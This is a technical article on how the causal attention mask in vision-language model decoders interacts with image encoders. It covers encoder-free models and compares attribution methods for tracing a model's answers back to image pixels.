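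The researchers trained this model with different token orders. The table gives the average of five training runs, scaled so that an earlier model, Video-3D LLM, scores 100. In the versions with sampled points, an algorithm picks 4,096 tokens spread across the room and the camera views.

| Tokens | Order | Overall score | Describing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All views | patch order, view by view | 101.1 | 98.8 |
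| All views | random, new at every pass | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| Sampled points | grouped by object | 100.5 | 100.0 |
| Sampled points | patch order | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Sampled points | as sampled | 95.3 | 89.2 |
| Sampled points | random, new at every pass | 94.3 | 84.9 |

With all views, patch order scores 4.1 points higher than random order, far more than the spread of about 0.6 points between runs. A stable order therefore helps, even though each token includes its own location.

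However, like the image swap, reordering the tokens changes both their position labels and the causal order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask. *Pts3D-LLM* attributes the difference to the position encoding. The model also can't learn a fixed arrangement when the order changes at every pass, and the decoder's earlier training on ordinary video favours patch order.

The advantage of grouping by object has even more possible explanations. This order puts the points inside detected objects at the end of the sequence, where they can attend to more earlier tokens and are closer to the question. The grouping also comes from an object detector, so it gives the decoder information about which points belong together.

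Clark and colleagues' Molmo2 experiment is a more direct test for video because it changed the mask itself. Two-way attention brought only small gains, so the causal mask may reduce performance only slightly on average, even where the encoder has connected almost none of the patch pairs.

### Models without an encoder

Encoder-free models do not mix information between image patches before the decoder. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google DeepMind replaced a 550-million-parameter vision encoder with a single 35-million-parameter matrix that maps each patch of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the decoder's input space. The model scores 88.4 on a test with infographics, close to the 89.3 of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 that has an encoder. If encoder mixing makes the causal mask harmless, the mask should seriously reduce performance in a model like this.

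Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured that damage in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* They trained encoder-based and encoder-free models in 11 sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters, with the same data, training settings and number of image tokens. The encoder-based models use SigLIP 2 and a causal mask. Most of the encoder-free models let tokens within an image attend to each other in both directions, but one set is fully causal.

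They compared the two masks by the compute needed to reach the same loss (the model's average error in predicting text):

efficiency of the causal mask = compute with two-way attention / compute with the causal mask

A value below 1 means the causal model needs more compute. For text that follows an image, the average was 0.990, so the causal models needed about 1% more compute. For text without images, the average was 1.011, so they needed slightly less.

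These differences are tiny. Chen and colleagues' fitted curves imply that 1% less compute raises the part of the loss that training can remove by only about 0.4%. The text result also gives a sense of the noise. The two masks are identical on sequences without images, so the 1.1% difference on text must come from an indirect effect on the shared weights or from chance, and it is as large as the difference on multimodal data. The researchers also did not retune the training settings for the causal models, which may have slightly disadvantaged those models.

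Chen and colleagues found that the advantage of two-way attention on multimodal data grew with compute, while the harm to text performance shrank. They interpret this as the decoder taking over the encoder's role of connecting patches. In encoder-free models, image tokens also move away from their input vectors in much earlier layers, which fits this interpretation.

The study trained its encoder-based models only with the causal mask, so it does not measure how much the mask hurts their performance. To show that the mask does little harm because of the encoder, it would need to compare the mask's effect in models with and without one.

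The encoder-free result still limits how much compute the encoder's mixing could save by offsetting the causal mask. Without an encoder, the mask raises the compute needed by about 1%, on average and at this scale, so even if the mask has no effect when there is an encoder, the mixing saves only that 1%. Removing the encoder has a much larger effect. At the largest budget in Chen and colleagues' fits, encoder-free models with two-way attention needed about 1.6 times as much decoder compute to match the encoder-based ones.

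So encoder mixing may not be the main reason the causal mask does little harm. Text tokens can attend to every patch, and earlier and later patches overlap in content. Both facts probably also limit the harm, and neither depends on an encoder.

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) offer evidence on what else the encoder contributes. They trained every part of their models from scratch and used two-way attention within each image throughout. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder. Each addition has about 400 million parameters, the same as the encoder.

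| Model | Average on visual questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| No encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| No encoder, wider and deeper decoder | 38.8 | 25.1 |
| No encoder, image-only feed-forward networks in layers 1–8 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| No encoder, image-only feed-forward networks in layers 21–28 | 35.1 | 23.3 |

Neither two-way attention in the decoder nor a larger decoder made up for the missing encoder. Adding feed-forward networks reserved for image tokens in the early layers closed the average gap, and most of the gap on text and charts. These networks add no new links between patches, so much of the encoder's value seems to lie in processing dedicated to images, at least when the decoder already has two-way attention. Brown and colleagues did not train causal versions, so the same networks might help less under a causal mask.

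The 1% figure may not hold for much larger models. Chen and colleagues' multimodal comparison covers compute budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations, while they estimate that Kimi K2.5, a recent flagship model, took about 10²⁵. If the benefit of two-way attention keeps growing over that range, the causal mask could substantially reduce the performance of encoder-free models. The loss is also averaged over many words, including some that a model can predict from the preceding text alone, so a small average difference could hide a larger one on questions that depend on comparing distant details.

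## Tracing an answer back to pixels through both stages

The causal mask can change an explanation of a model's answers even when it leaves the answers unchanged. The usual explanation is a heat map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most for a word in the answer. The map is drawn from an attribution, a calculation that divides credit for the word among the inputs. Many methods divide the credit among the image tokens in the decoder, then colour each token's patch of the picture according to its share.

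The encoder mixes information between patches, so part of the credit assigned to an image token belongs to pixels outside its own patch. The painting step assumes that each token depends only on its own patch, so a map over pixels needs a further step that traces each token's credit back through the encoder.

### The chain rule and its attention counterpart

Let p(k) be the pixels of patch *k*, z(i) the encoder's output at position *i*, h(i) the image token that the connector makes from it, and y the decoder's score for the answer word. If the connector works on one vector at a time, as in LLaVA-1.5, the effect of a small change in the pixels is

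∂y/∂p(k) = Σᵢ ∂y/∂h(i) · ∂h(i)/∂z(i) · ∂z(i)/∂p(k)

The three factors come from the decoder, the connector and the encoder. The sum runs over all image tokens because patch *k* can influence the answer through any of them. A heat map over image tokens uses only the first factor, and overlaying it on the picture ignores every term in which *i* and *k* differ. For a given set of weights, the decoder's mask affects only the first factor.

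Attention-based methods work with shares instead of derivatives. Let t be the row of weights with which the text reads the image positions. D(i, j) is the share of decoder position *i* that comes from image token *j*, and E(i, k) is the share of encoder output *i* that comes from patch *k*. With a matrix C for the connector, the credit for the patches is

c = t D C E

If every row sums to one, the credit also sums to one. In LLaVA-1.5, C is the identity matrix. In Gemma 3, which pools 4,096 patches into 256 image tokens, C divides each token's credit among 16 encoder outputs.

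### Three patches, two stages

In the earlier toy decoder, with one layer of uniform causal attention, the image tokens A, B and C get these credits:

t D = (0.611, 0.278, 0.111)

Now add an encoder in which each output draws 0.6 of its content from its own patch and 0.2 from each of the other two. The pixels of patch A get credit through all three tokens:

0.6 × 0.611 + 0.2 × 0.278 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.444

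| Credit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, causal mask | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Pixels, causal mask, encoder mixes partly | 0.444 | 0.311 | 0.244 |
| Pixels, causal mask, encoder mixes fully | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Tokens or pixels, image-bidirectional mask | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

An encoder that "mixes fully" has identical rows, here a third from each patch, so the decoder's preference for A makes no difference.

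The partly mixing encoder is a blend of no mixing and full mixing. With N patches, let I be the identity matrix and U the matrix in which every entry is 1/N, and write

E = aI + (1 − a)U

Let c be the credit for the image tokens and u the row in which every patch gets 1/N. Because the credits in c sum to one, cU = u, and so

cE − u = a(c − u)

The encoder therefore multiplies the decoder's tilt by *a*. In the example, *a* is 0.4, so A's surplus over an equal share falls from 0.278 to 0.111. The difference in credit between two masks shrinks by the same factor.

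The rule depends on the encoder mixing evenly across the whole image. Local mixing removes much less of a gradual tilt. Suppose five patches in a row have credits in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, and each encoder output takes half its content from its own patch and a quarter from each neighbour. The middle patch gets 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3, the same as before. Since information about small objects stays mostly near their own patches, a tilt in the credit for such details could remain largely unchanged by the encoder.

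All these figures come from a model of attention credit, not from measurements of a trained network. The model leaves out feed-forward networks and the content of the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) similarly cautions that the standard method of this kind describes propagation through attention, not how the hidden vectors change.

### Attention rollout and the amount of mixing

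That standard method comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. A layer adds its attention output to the old vector, so they average each layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix,

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

and multiply the results across layers. In the three-patch decoder, this halves the tilt and gives token credits of 0.472, 0.306 and 0.222.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured how much each word mattered by blanking out one word at a time. The rank correlation with these measurements was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. In a second model, which classified sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Neither model had a causal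 mask, and they warn that rollout in a masked decoder would favour the first tokens.

Multiplying the decoder's rollout by the encoder's traces the answer back to the patches, but the result depends heavily on the fixed weight of one half. Suppose CLIP's 24 layers all spread their attention evenly over the patches. Each layer then has *a* = 0.5, and the factors multiply to 0.5²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Any tilt from the decoder would vanish from the pixel map, even if the attention updates were tiny compared with the vectors they were added to, because the calculation assumes thorough mixing instead of measuring it.

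Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, deal with the two stages explicitly. They weight each attention matrix by the gradient of the chosen output, set negative values to zero, and average over heads. This makes the map specific to one output, which rollout is not. For a model whose decoder reads the encoder through cross-attention, they then combine three matrices:

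credit = (decoder self-attention)ᵀ × cross-attention × encoder self-attention

Each self-attention matrix here represents the accumulated mixing over all layers of its network. It is the identity matrix plus a second matrix that represents exchange between tokens. Each row of the second matrix is scaled to sum to one.

They tested the method on DETR, an object detector, by turning its heat maps into object outlines and scoring the outlines by average precision. The full method scored 13.1. Without the self-attention terms it scored 11.5, and for large objects the score fell from 24.6 to 20.5. Rollout scored 0.1. The ablation removes the decoder's self-attention along with the encoder's, so not all of the drop comes from ignoring the encoder. (DETR also has a convolutional network before its encoder, and the maps don't cross that.)

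The same terms made little difference on LXMERT, which answers questions about images. Chefer and colleagues removed image regions from least to most important and measured accuracy, which should stay high if the map is good. The area under the accuracy curve was 63.2 with the terms and 62.2 without them. When they removed the most important regions first, where lower is better, the version without the terms did slightly better (50.6 against 51.1). They point out that LXMERT receives only 36 preselected regions, so the top region is usually the same with or without the terms.

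Their scaling also includes an assumption about mixing. For the encoder with uniform attention and equal gradients on every link, it gives *a* = 0.5 regardless of the number of layers. Patch A's surplus of 0.278 would fall to 0.139 under this scaling and to almost zero under rollout. Two reasonable methods could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the mask affects the pixel map, even when applied to the same encoder and decoder.

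### Errors of scale and sign

Without scaling, the problem is worse because gradient-weighted attention values can be very small, so adding the identity matrix makes it look as if tokens barely exchanged information. In the DETR test, leaving out the scaling lowered average precision from 13.1 to 11.7.

Rows on different scales can even reverse a ranking. In the three-patch example, suppose the encoder's row for token C is ten times as large as the other two. After the final map is rescaled to sum to one, C gets 0.422 and A gets 0.322, which reverses their order even though neither network has changed.

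Multiplying the two finished heat maps position by position is also wrong. In the example, each patch contributes a third of the encoder's content on average, so the encoder's overall map is flat. Multiplying by it leaves the decoder's credits at 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111, and the shrinkage disappears. The matrix product is needed because credit has to move between positions.

Signs matter because one image token can count for an answer and another against it. Suppose two tokens have credits of +1.0 and −0.6, and each draws half its content from the same patch. The patch's credit should be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Setting the negative credit to zero gives 0.5, and ignoring the sign gives 0.8. Chefer and colleagues' method makes the first error. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) includes a comparison showing that rollout is based on attention weights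 alone. These weights are never negative, so rollout cannot represent evidence against an answer.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

Software can compute gradients with respect to the pixels by applying the chain rule through both stages in one backward pass, which avoids errors of scale and sign between them. This works even with a frozen encoder, because freezing fixes the weights but still lets gradients pass through. However, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If two signs in a picture both show the answer, changing either one slightly may not affect the output, and then both get little credit.

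Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, found pronounced noise in vision transformers but none in language models. In a vision-language model, the encoder is therefore harder to trace through than the decoder.

Their own method starts with the answer's score and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs. In a linear layer with inputs x(i), weights W(j, i) and outputs z(j), the rule is essentially

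R(i) = Σⱼ W(j, i) x(i) R(j) / z(j)

If an output of 10 is the sum of 14 and −4, the first input gets 140% of the output's relevance and the second gets −40%. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what constant terms absorb, so scores in different layers can be compared. Achtibat and colleagues derived further rules for attention, including its softmax step. Their method also covers the feed-forward networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that some early versions of relevance propagation for transformers left these networks out. That omission would be serious in LLaVA-1.5, because the trained model relies more on feed-forward updates to image tokens than on attention updates.

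In principle, AttnLRP could trace an answer all the way back to the pixels. To reduce noise, though, Achtibat and colleagues use a different rule for linear layers in vision transformers, one that gives positive contributions extra weight. A full trace would have to switch rules at the connector, and it isn't clear how much that would distort the balance of positive and negative contributions. Achtibat and colleagues evaluated language models and vision transformers separately.

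Where a gradient method stops also matters. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) compared three kinds of map for LLaVA-1.5: the decoder's attention maps, the paper's own method, and Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients. The Grad-CAM map used the last layer of the vision encoder, so the gradients passed back through the decoder but through almost none of the encoder. It did worse than the other two at finding patches that restored the answer. The test used only eight samples, and its result isn't evidence against tracing through the encoder.

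### Methods that stop at the image tokens

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, take the decoder's final vector at each image position and score it for the word they want to explain:

map(i) = max(0, f(i) · w)

where f(i) is the final vector and w is the decoder's output weight vector for the word. They then subtract an estimate of what earlier words contributed and filter out isolated bright spots. The method never enters the encoder, and it doesn't really trace the answer through the decoder either. No later layer exists in which the text could attend to those final vectors, so they cannot have influenced the word. They show where the decoder has formed a vector that matches the word, which often coincides with the object.

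Li and colleagues judged the maps by their overlap with human-drawn outlines. On captions from Qwen2-VL-2B, the average overlap for object words was 27.4% with Token Activation Map, 21.2% with Grad-CAM, 9.9% with AttnLRP and 5.7% with rollout. They ran AttnLRP only from the output to the image tokens.

This comparison favors maps that look right to people, and an accurate token map may not look right. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that some models store an object's position in the background tokens above and below it. An accurate token map would highlight that background and score lower as a result. Tracing back through the encoder could return some of the attribution to the object's pixels.

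Faithfulness tests instead measure how the answer's probability changes as inputs are removed or restored. In a deletion test, researchers remove inputs from most to least credited and track how fast the probability falls. In an insertion test, they start with the inputs removed and restore them in the same order. A good map has a high average probability during insertion and a low one during deletion. Li and colleagues object that removing part of an image changes the text the model writes, which makes the probabilities hard to compare. The objection is fair if the model writes a new answer each time, but researchers can hold the original answer fixed and measure its probability.

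Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, did this for VTRACE, a method for models that write out their reasoning before answering. An image token can affect the answer directly or through words in the reasoning. VTRACE puts the direct links between tokens in a matrix W, scaled by its largest entry, and adds up paths of every length:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where γ sets the weight of longer paths. The sum is finite because tokens affect only later tokens. With the image-bidirectional mask, paths could loop between image tokens, and the formula would need a γ small enough for the sum to converge.

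Indirect paths can make a large difference. In one example, the image token showing a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by its direct effect, 51st by its strongest single path and 2nd when all paths counted. On MMStar questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, removing and restoring only image tokens gave these results:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
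| Attention rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 |

AttnLRP does fairly well here despite its poor overlap with human outlines, though the models and tasks differ.

VTRACE also corrects a difference in scale between image and text scores. Other methods tended to score text tokens higher, and in one example two of them put no image token in their top ten. Yuan and colleagues blank out all the image tokens and all the text tokens, separately and together, then rescale the image scores to match the image's measured share of the effect on the answer. With image and text ranked together, this improved the average deletion score from 0.200 to 0.187. Similar rescaling could help join encoder and decoder maps, because it sets the scale by an effect on the answer instead of by convention.

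But VTRACE traces credit only to the image tokens, and the test removes image tokens too. This removal happens after the encoder has run, so neighbouring tokens may still contain copies of the removed patch's content. Good scores therefore show that a map is faithful to the decoder's input, but not that the pixels under a bright token mattered.

### Masking pixels and running the whole model

The simplest way to cross the encoder is to change the picture and rerun everything. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, do this with a method called EAGLE. It divides the image into regions of similar colour, 64 in the best version, and builds up a set S one region at a time. At each step it adds the region that most increases

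p(answer | only S) + 1 − p(answer | everything except S)

For a passage of several tokens, it sums this over the tokens. The first term favours regions that are sufficient for the answer, and the last favours regions that are necessary for it. The total includes every route from the pixels to the answer, regardless of which image tokens it passes through.

The table gives results for single words in captions. "Pointing" is how often the brightest point fell inside the box around the right object.

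| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: insertion / deletion | Pointing | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: insertion / deletion | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.406 / 0.404 | 25% | 0.417 / 0.477 | 22% |
| iGOS++ | 0.409 / 0.381 | 66% | 0.482 / 0.348 | 67% |
| Token Activation Map | 0.386 / 0.416 | 18% | 0.577 / 0.317 | 54% |
| EAGLE | 0.640 / 0.205 | 81% | 0.811 / 0.213 | 78% |

LLaVA-CAM is related to Grad-CAM. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) first picks out the words in an answer whose probability depends on the image, then uses a version of iGOS++ to optimise a mask over the image.

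Ranking parts of the picture at random would give equal insertion and deletion scores on average, because both tests would keep random parts. By that standard, LLaVA-CAM and Token Activation Map do no better than chance on LLaVA-1.5. Token Activation Map does much better on Qwen2.5-VL, so its final-layer vectors are a useful guide to the relevant pixels in some models but not others.

EAGLE leads in the insertion and deletion tests partly because it chooses regions by almost the same quantities that those tests measure. It also leads in the pointing results, which are more independent of its method. However, it is slow. Ordering 64 regions takes 2,080 trials by Chen and colleagues' count, and tracing one word from LLaVA-1.5 took 283 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for Token Activation Map. Partly blank pictures are also unlike the model's ordinary training data, so some changes in the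 answer may come from the blanking itself.

Masking also cannot show which image tokens carried the information, but a two-step test could. The first step blanks one patch in the picture and reruns the whole model, and the change in the output is the patch's total effect. The second step restores the original image tokens, except for that patch's token, which comes from the blanked run. The change in the output is now the effect through the patch's own token, and subtracting it from the total gives a rough measure of the effect through other tokens. Running the test under both masks would show directly how much the encoder reduces the decoder's tilt.

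### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3

A heat map can link pixels to an answer, but it doesn't show the steps between them. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to recover those steps for Gemma 3 4B. They trained a replacement, called a transcoder, for the feed-forward network in each of the decoder's 34 layers. Each transcoder approximates the original network's output using a large set of features, only 48 of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as a planet or a group of three objects.

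The researchers then built a graph for each prompt. Its nodes are the tokens at the decoder's input, the active features and the possible next words. The link from node *s* to node *t* has the strength

A(s → t) = activation of s × w(s → t)

where w is the effect of a small change in *s* on the input to *t*. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt, which makes the model linear around it. The links into a node then add up to the node's input, and negative effects keep their signs. But the graph cannot explain why the attention patterns arose. If a patch matters because it draws attention to another patch, that part of its influence gets no credit.

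Gemma 3 uses the image-bidirectional mask, and the graphs allow links between image positions in both directions. The trace stops at the 256 image tokens. For the SigLIP encoder, Yang and colleagues compute a separate attention rollout over its last few layers, using only the heads with the most concentrated attention. They then pool the result from 4,096 patches to 256 positions. They use these maps to help people name the features, but do not multiply them into the graph.

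Keeping the graph and the rollout separate avoids a serious error of scale and sign, because the graph contains signed effects on a particular word, while the rollout contains positive shares of attention that are the same for every word. But it also means that the circuits start at the decoder's input, not at the picture. The researchers acknowledge that the encoder maps sometimes miss the relevant region. A more consistent extension would multiply each image token's effect in the graph by the encoder's own derivative, as in the chain rule, although noisy vision-transformer gradients would remain a problem.

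Interventions support the decoder part of the trace. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on those for Earth, the later features and the output also changed to Earth. The study covers one model and has no quantitative evaluation, partly because people have to identify each circuit by hand.

In one case studied by Yang and colleagues, Gemma 3 was given a picture of a hand with six fingers and answered five. The graph contained a direct path from the image tokens through features for a hand and the number five, but no feature for six. Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoder may not have represented the extra finger strongly enough, or that the decoder may not have used that information. Their graph cannot distinguish these explanations because it stops at the image tokens. A linear probe could test whether the number of fingers can be decoded from those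 tokens, and masking the extra finger would show whether its pixels affected the answer.

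## When the decoder's mask changes which patches get credit

In Gemma 3, information can pass between image tokens in both directions. A causal mask lets it pass only from earlier tokens to later ones, so two models with different masks can reach the same answer by passing information along different paths.

Suppose a picture shows a cup on the top shelf and a bowl on the bottom shelf, and the user asks which is larger. Under the causal mask, the bowl's image tokens can attend to the cup's, but not the reverse. If the decoder compares the two before the text tokens gather information from the image, only the bowl's tokens or later ones can hold the result. Under the image-bidirectional mask, the cup's tokens could hold it too. Both models may answer "the bowl", while a map of the text's attention to the image tokens highlights only the bowl in the causal model and both objects in the bidirectional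 one. Tracing the answer back to the pixels should credit both objects in both models, though perhaps in different proportions.

The mask matters less for other questions. If the answer is a word on a street sign and the text tokens attend directly to the sign's tokens, the map should look much the same under either mask. If the answer depends on the whole scene and the encoder has spread that information evenly, the two masks can give different maps over image tokens but the same map over pixels, as in the three-patch example.

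### Two opposite tilts

Because of the causal mask, early image tokens have more paths to the decoder's output, so credit traced back to the decoder's input leans towards them. Credit measured deeper in the decoder can instead lean towards the end of the image, because late tokens have gathered more information from other patches.

A single model can show both tilts. Suppose the three-patch decoder still has uniform causal attention in its first layer, but the text token in the second layer gives more weight to positions that have gathered information from more patches, attending to A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3.

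| Where the credit is measured | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions the text attends to in the second layer | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Tokens at the decoder's input | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The second map is the exact reverse of the first, and under these assumptions the same happens with any number of tokens. Both maps are correct, but one shows where the information was when the text collected it, and the other shows where it entered the decoder. Someone who compares two published heat maps without checking which layer each describes could easily conclude that the models work differently.

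In real decoders the tilt towards early tokens is weaker than simple attention calculations suggest. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied rollout in text-only models. They represent each layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A is the layer's attention matrix and λ is the weight of the attention update relative to the old vector. Standard rollout sets λ to one half everywhere, but they estimate it separately for each layer. They prove, under a mild assumption about the attention pattern, that the causal mask moves credit towards early tokens as layers accumulate. A smaller λ moves it back towards late tokens, and so does a position encoding that favours nearby tokens. The combined result is often U-shaped, with the least credit in the middle.

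One test compared calculated credit with measured influence, such as the effect of blanking out a token, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the two was 0.62 for the attention-only calculation of Wu and colleagues, who proved that credit collapses onto the first token in very deep networks, and 0.09 for the calculation with estimated weights. Rollout with a fixed weight of one half did about as badly as the attention-only version, so a tilt toward early tokens in an ordinary rollout map may come largely from the method.

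For vision-language models, the clearest measurements show a tilt towards the end of the image. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, averaged the attention that LLaVA-1.5's text tokens pay to each image token and fitted the curve

f(x) = μ exp(σx)

where x runs from 0 at the first image token to 1 at the last. Attention at the end is therefore exp(σ) times attention at the start. Across four benchmarks and four ways of measuring the attention, σ ranged from 0.70 to 1.52, so the last image tokens received between 2 and 4.6 times as much attention as the first.

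Gathering inside the decoder can't fully explain the tilt, because the tilt already appears in the first attention layer. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how much each of LLaVA's image tokens contributes to the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". Most of the contribution came through that layer from roughly the last 36 tokens, which cover the bottom row and half of the one above. In that layer's input, the image tokens are still the connector's outputs and have not yet gathered anything in the decoder.

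A map that leans towards the bottom of the picture is not enough to show an effect of the causal mask. The position encoding, RoPE, is an obvious alternative explanation, since the last image tokens are closest to the question. When Zhao and colleagues left RoPE out of the scores they used to choose which image tokens to keep, average benchmark performance fell from 59.6 to 58.4. This is weak evidence against RoPE as the cause, because a model trained with RoPE may give poor scores without it. The encoder may also store useful information in the last patches, or the decoder may have learned from text to favour recent tokens.

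### What the mask forces to be zero

The mask also fixes some credit at exactly zero, whatever the image, the question or the weights. Let h(l, p) be the decoder's vector at position p after layer l. For any later layer m,

∂h(m, q) / ∂h(l, p) = 0 whenever q < p

Each layer moves information only to the same position or a later one, and no chain of such steps can lead back.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) applies this rule in a method that averages such derivatives over many examples to find which words a hidden vector makes more likely. For a decoder vector at position p, the method sums its effects only on text positions from p onwards. For a vector inside the vision encoder, it sums the effects on all text positions, because encoder patches and decoder tokens belong to different sequences.

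Two of these zeros matter for images. Inside a causal decoder, there is no path from a later patch to an earlier image token, or from the question to an image token placed before it.

An attribution tool that starts at the decoder's input will correctly report that the bottom right patch has no influence on the top left image token. This result applies only to the decoder, because CLIP has already connected the patches, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the token holds no information about the bottom right.

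The second zero applies to the whole model, because the question never enters CLIP. The image patches' representations therefore stay the same when the user asks about the windows instead of the car. If the heat map changes, the difference must arise in the text tokens, either in which image information they receive or in how they process it.

These zeros are also useful for testing attribution software. A program that assigns any credit along a forbidden path has a bug or ignores the mask.

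### What knockouts and patching can miss

Researchers often test a proposed route by intervening on it with attention knockout or activation patching. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the vector from another run, such as one with a different picture.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the top left image token holds information about a sign at the bottom right. In a causal decoder, blocking the top left token's attention to the sign changes nothing, because the mask already blocks it. Replacing the sign's tokens in decoder layer 5 can't change the top left token in layer 20 either. The mask guarantees both results, so neither can show that the encoder put no information about the sign in the top left token.

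A better test is to change the sign in the picture, rerun the encoder, and copy only the new top left vector into the original run. If the model's answer about the sign changes, the encoder must have put information about the sign in that token. If the answer stays the same, the token may still hold that information, because the text tokens can get the original information from the sign's own tokens.

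The choice of layer matters as well. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to 500 photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a particular object was present. They then restored the clean vectors for one group of tokens at a time and measured

recovery = (P_patched − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

where P is the probability of answering "yes". Their groups include image tokens before the object, on the object and after it, and they treat the ones before it as a control.

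Those earlier tokens can't attend to the object inside the decoder, so they are a good control for exchange there. They don't control well for the encoder's effect, because it may already have given them information about the object. Comparing the groups at several depths would help separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's. At the decoder's input, any information about the object in tokens outside it must come from the encoder or from the surrounding scene. If the later tokens' advantage over the earlier ones grows in deeper layers, the extra recovery probably comes from information they gathered in the decoder.

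Patching can also credit tokens far from the object, though measuring how far requires care. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) restored clean vectors in CLIP's encoder and compared each token's effect with how much its patch overlapped the object's bounding box. Across 100 examples the correlation was 0.062, and it was below 0.1 in the six vision-language models they tested.

The overlap measure, intersection over union, probably exaggerates the mismatch, because a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. In one of the main examples, a token that recovered 72% of the lost score had an overlap of 0.049, so its patch could lie entirely on the target. Some other influential tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence that the encoder moves useful information away from the object.

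Even where the mask leaves a path open, blocking that path may have little effect on the answer even if it carries image information, because the same information often travels by several routes. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) disabled LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention heads one at a time. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. They then disabled many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear model to the results. The model predicted the score well, and they could identify which heads mattered from its weights.

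The study applied the same method to image tokens. The method assigned credit to a small part of the main object and to a few background tokens, possibly because CLIP stores global information in those background tokens. In a causal decoder, some background tokens might also pick up information from earlier patches. The study ran this test only on ordinary causal LLaVA models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

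Information from the image can also reach the answer through the question tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) describes blocking the generated words from attending to the image while the question tokens still could. The model's F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, was 0.4. When only the question tokens lost access to the image, the model failed completely. A map of the direct links from the image to the answer would therefore miss an essential route.

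### The end-of-image token in Chameleon

The late tilt is most extreme when one token after the image collects a summary of the whole picture. Serra, Ortu and colleagues found this in Meta's Chameleon, which generates both text and images (*The Narrow Gate*, 2024). Chameleon uses a VQ-GAN instead of a CLIP-type encoder. This network turns the picture into a sequence of discrete codes that describe mostly local features, and the decoder has to connect them. A special end-of-image token follows, and the causal mask lets it attend to every image token.

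The researchers blocked the text from attending to either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. Each cell gives the scores on VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and COCO captioning, in that order.

| Model | Unmodified | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.25, 0.04 | 0.40, 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59, 0.47 | 0.39, 0.01 | – |
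| Emu3 | 0.57, 0.63 | 0.48, 0.33 | 0.42, 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.97 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.77, 0.68 | 0.37, 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51, 0.43 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.72, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.02 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking the end-of-image token hurts performance more than blocking the entire image. Emu3, which also uses a VQ-GAN, shows the same pattern for captions but not for VQAv2. In the other four models, which pass image information to the text through many image tokens, blocking the end-of-image token makes almost no difference.

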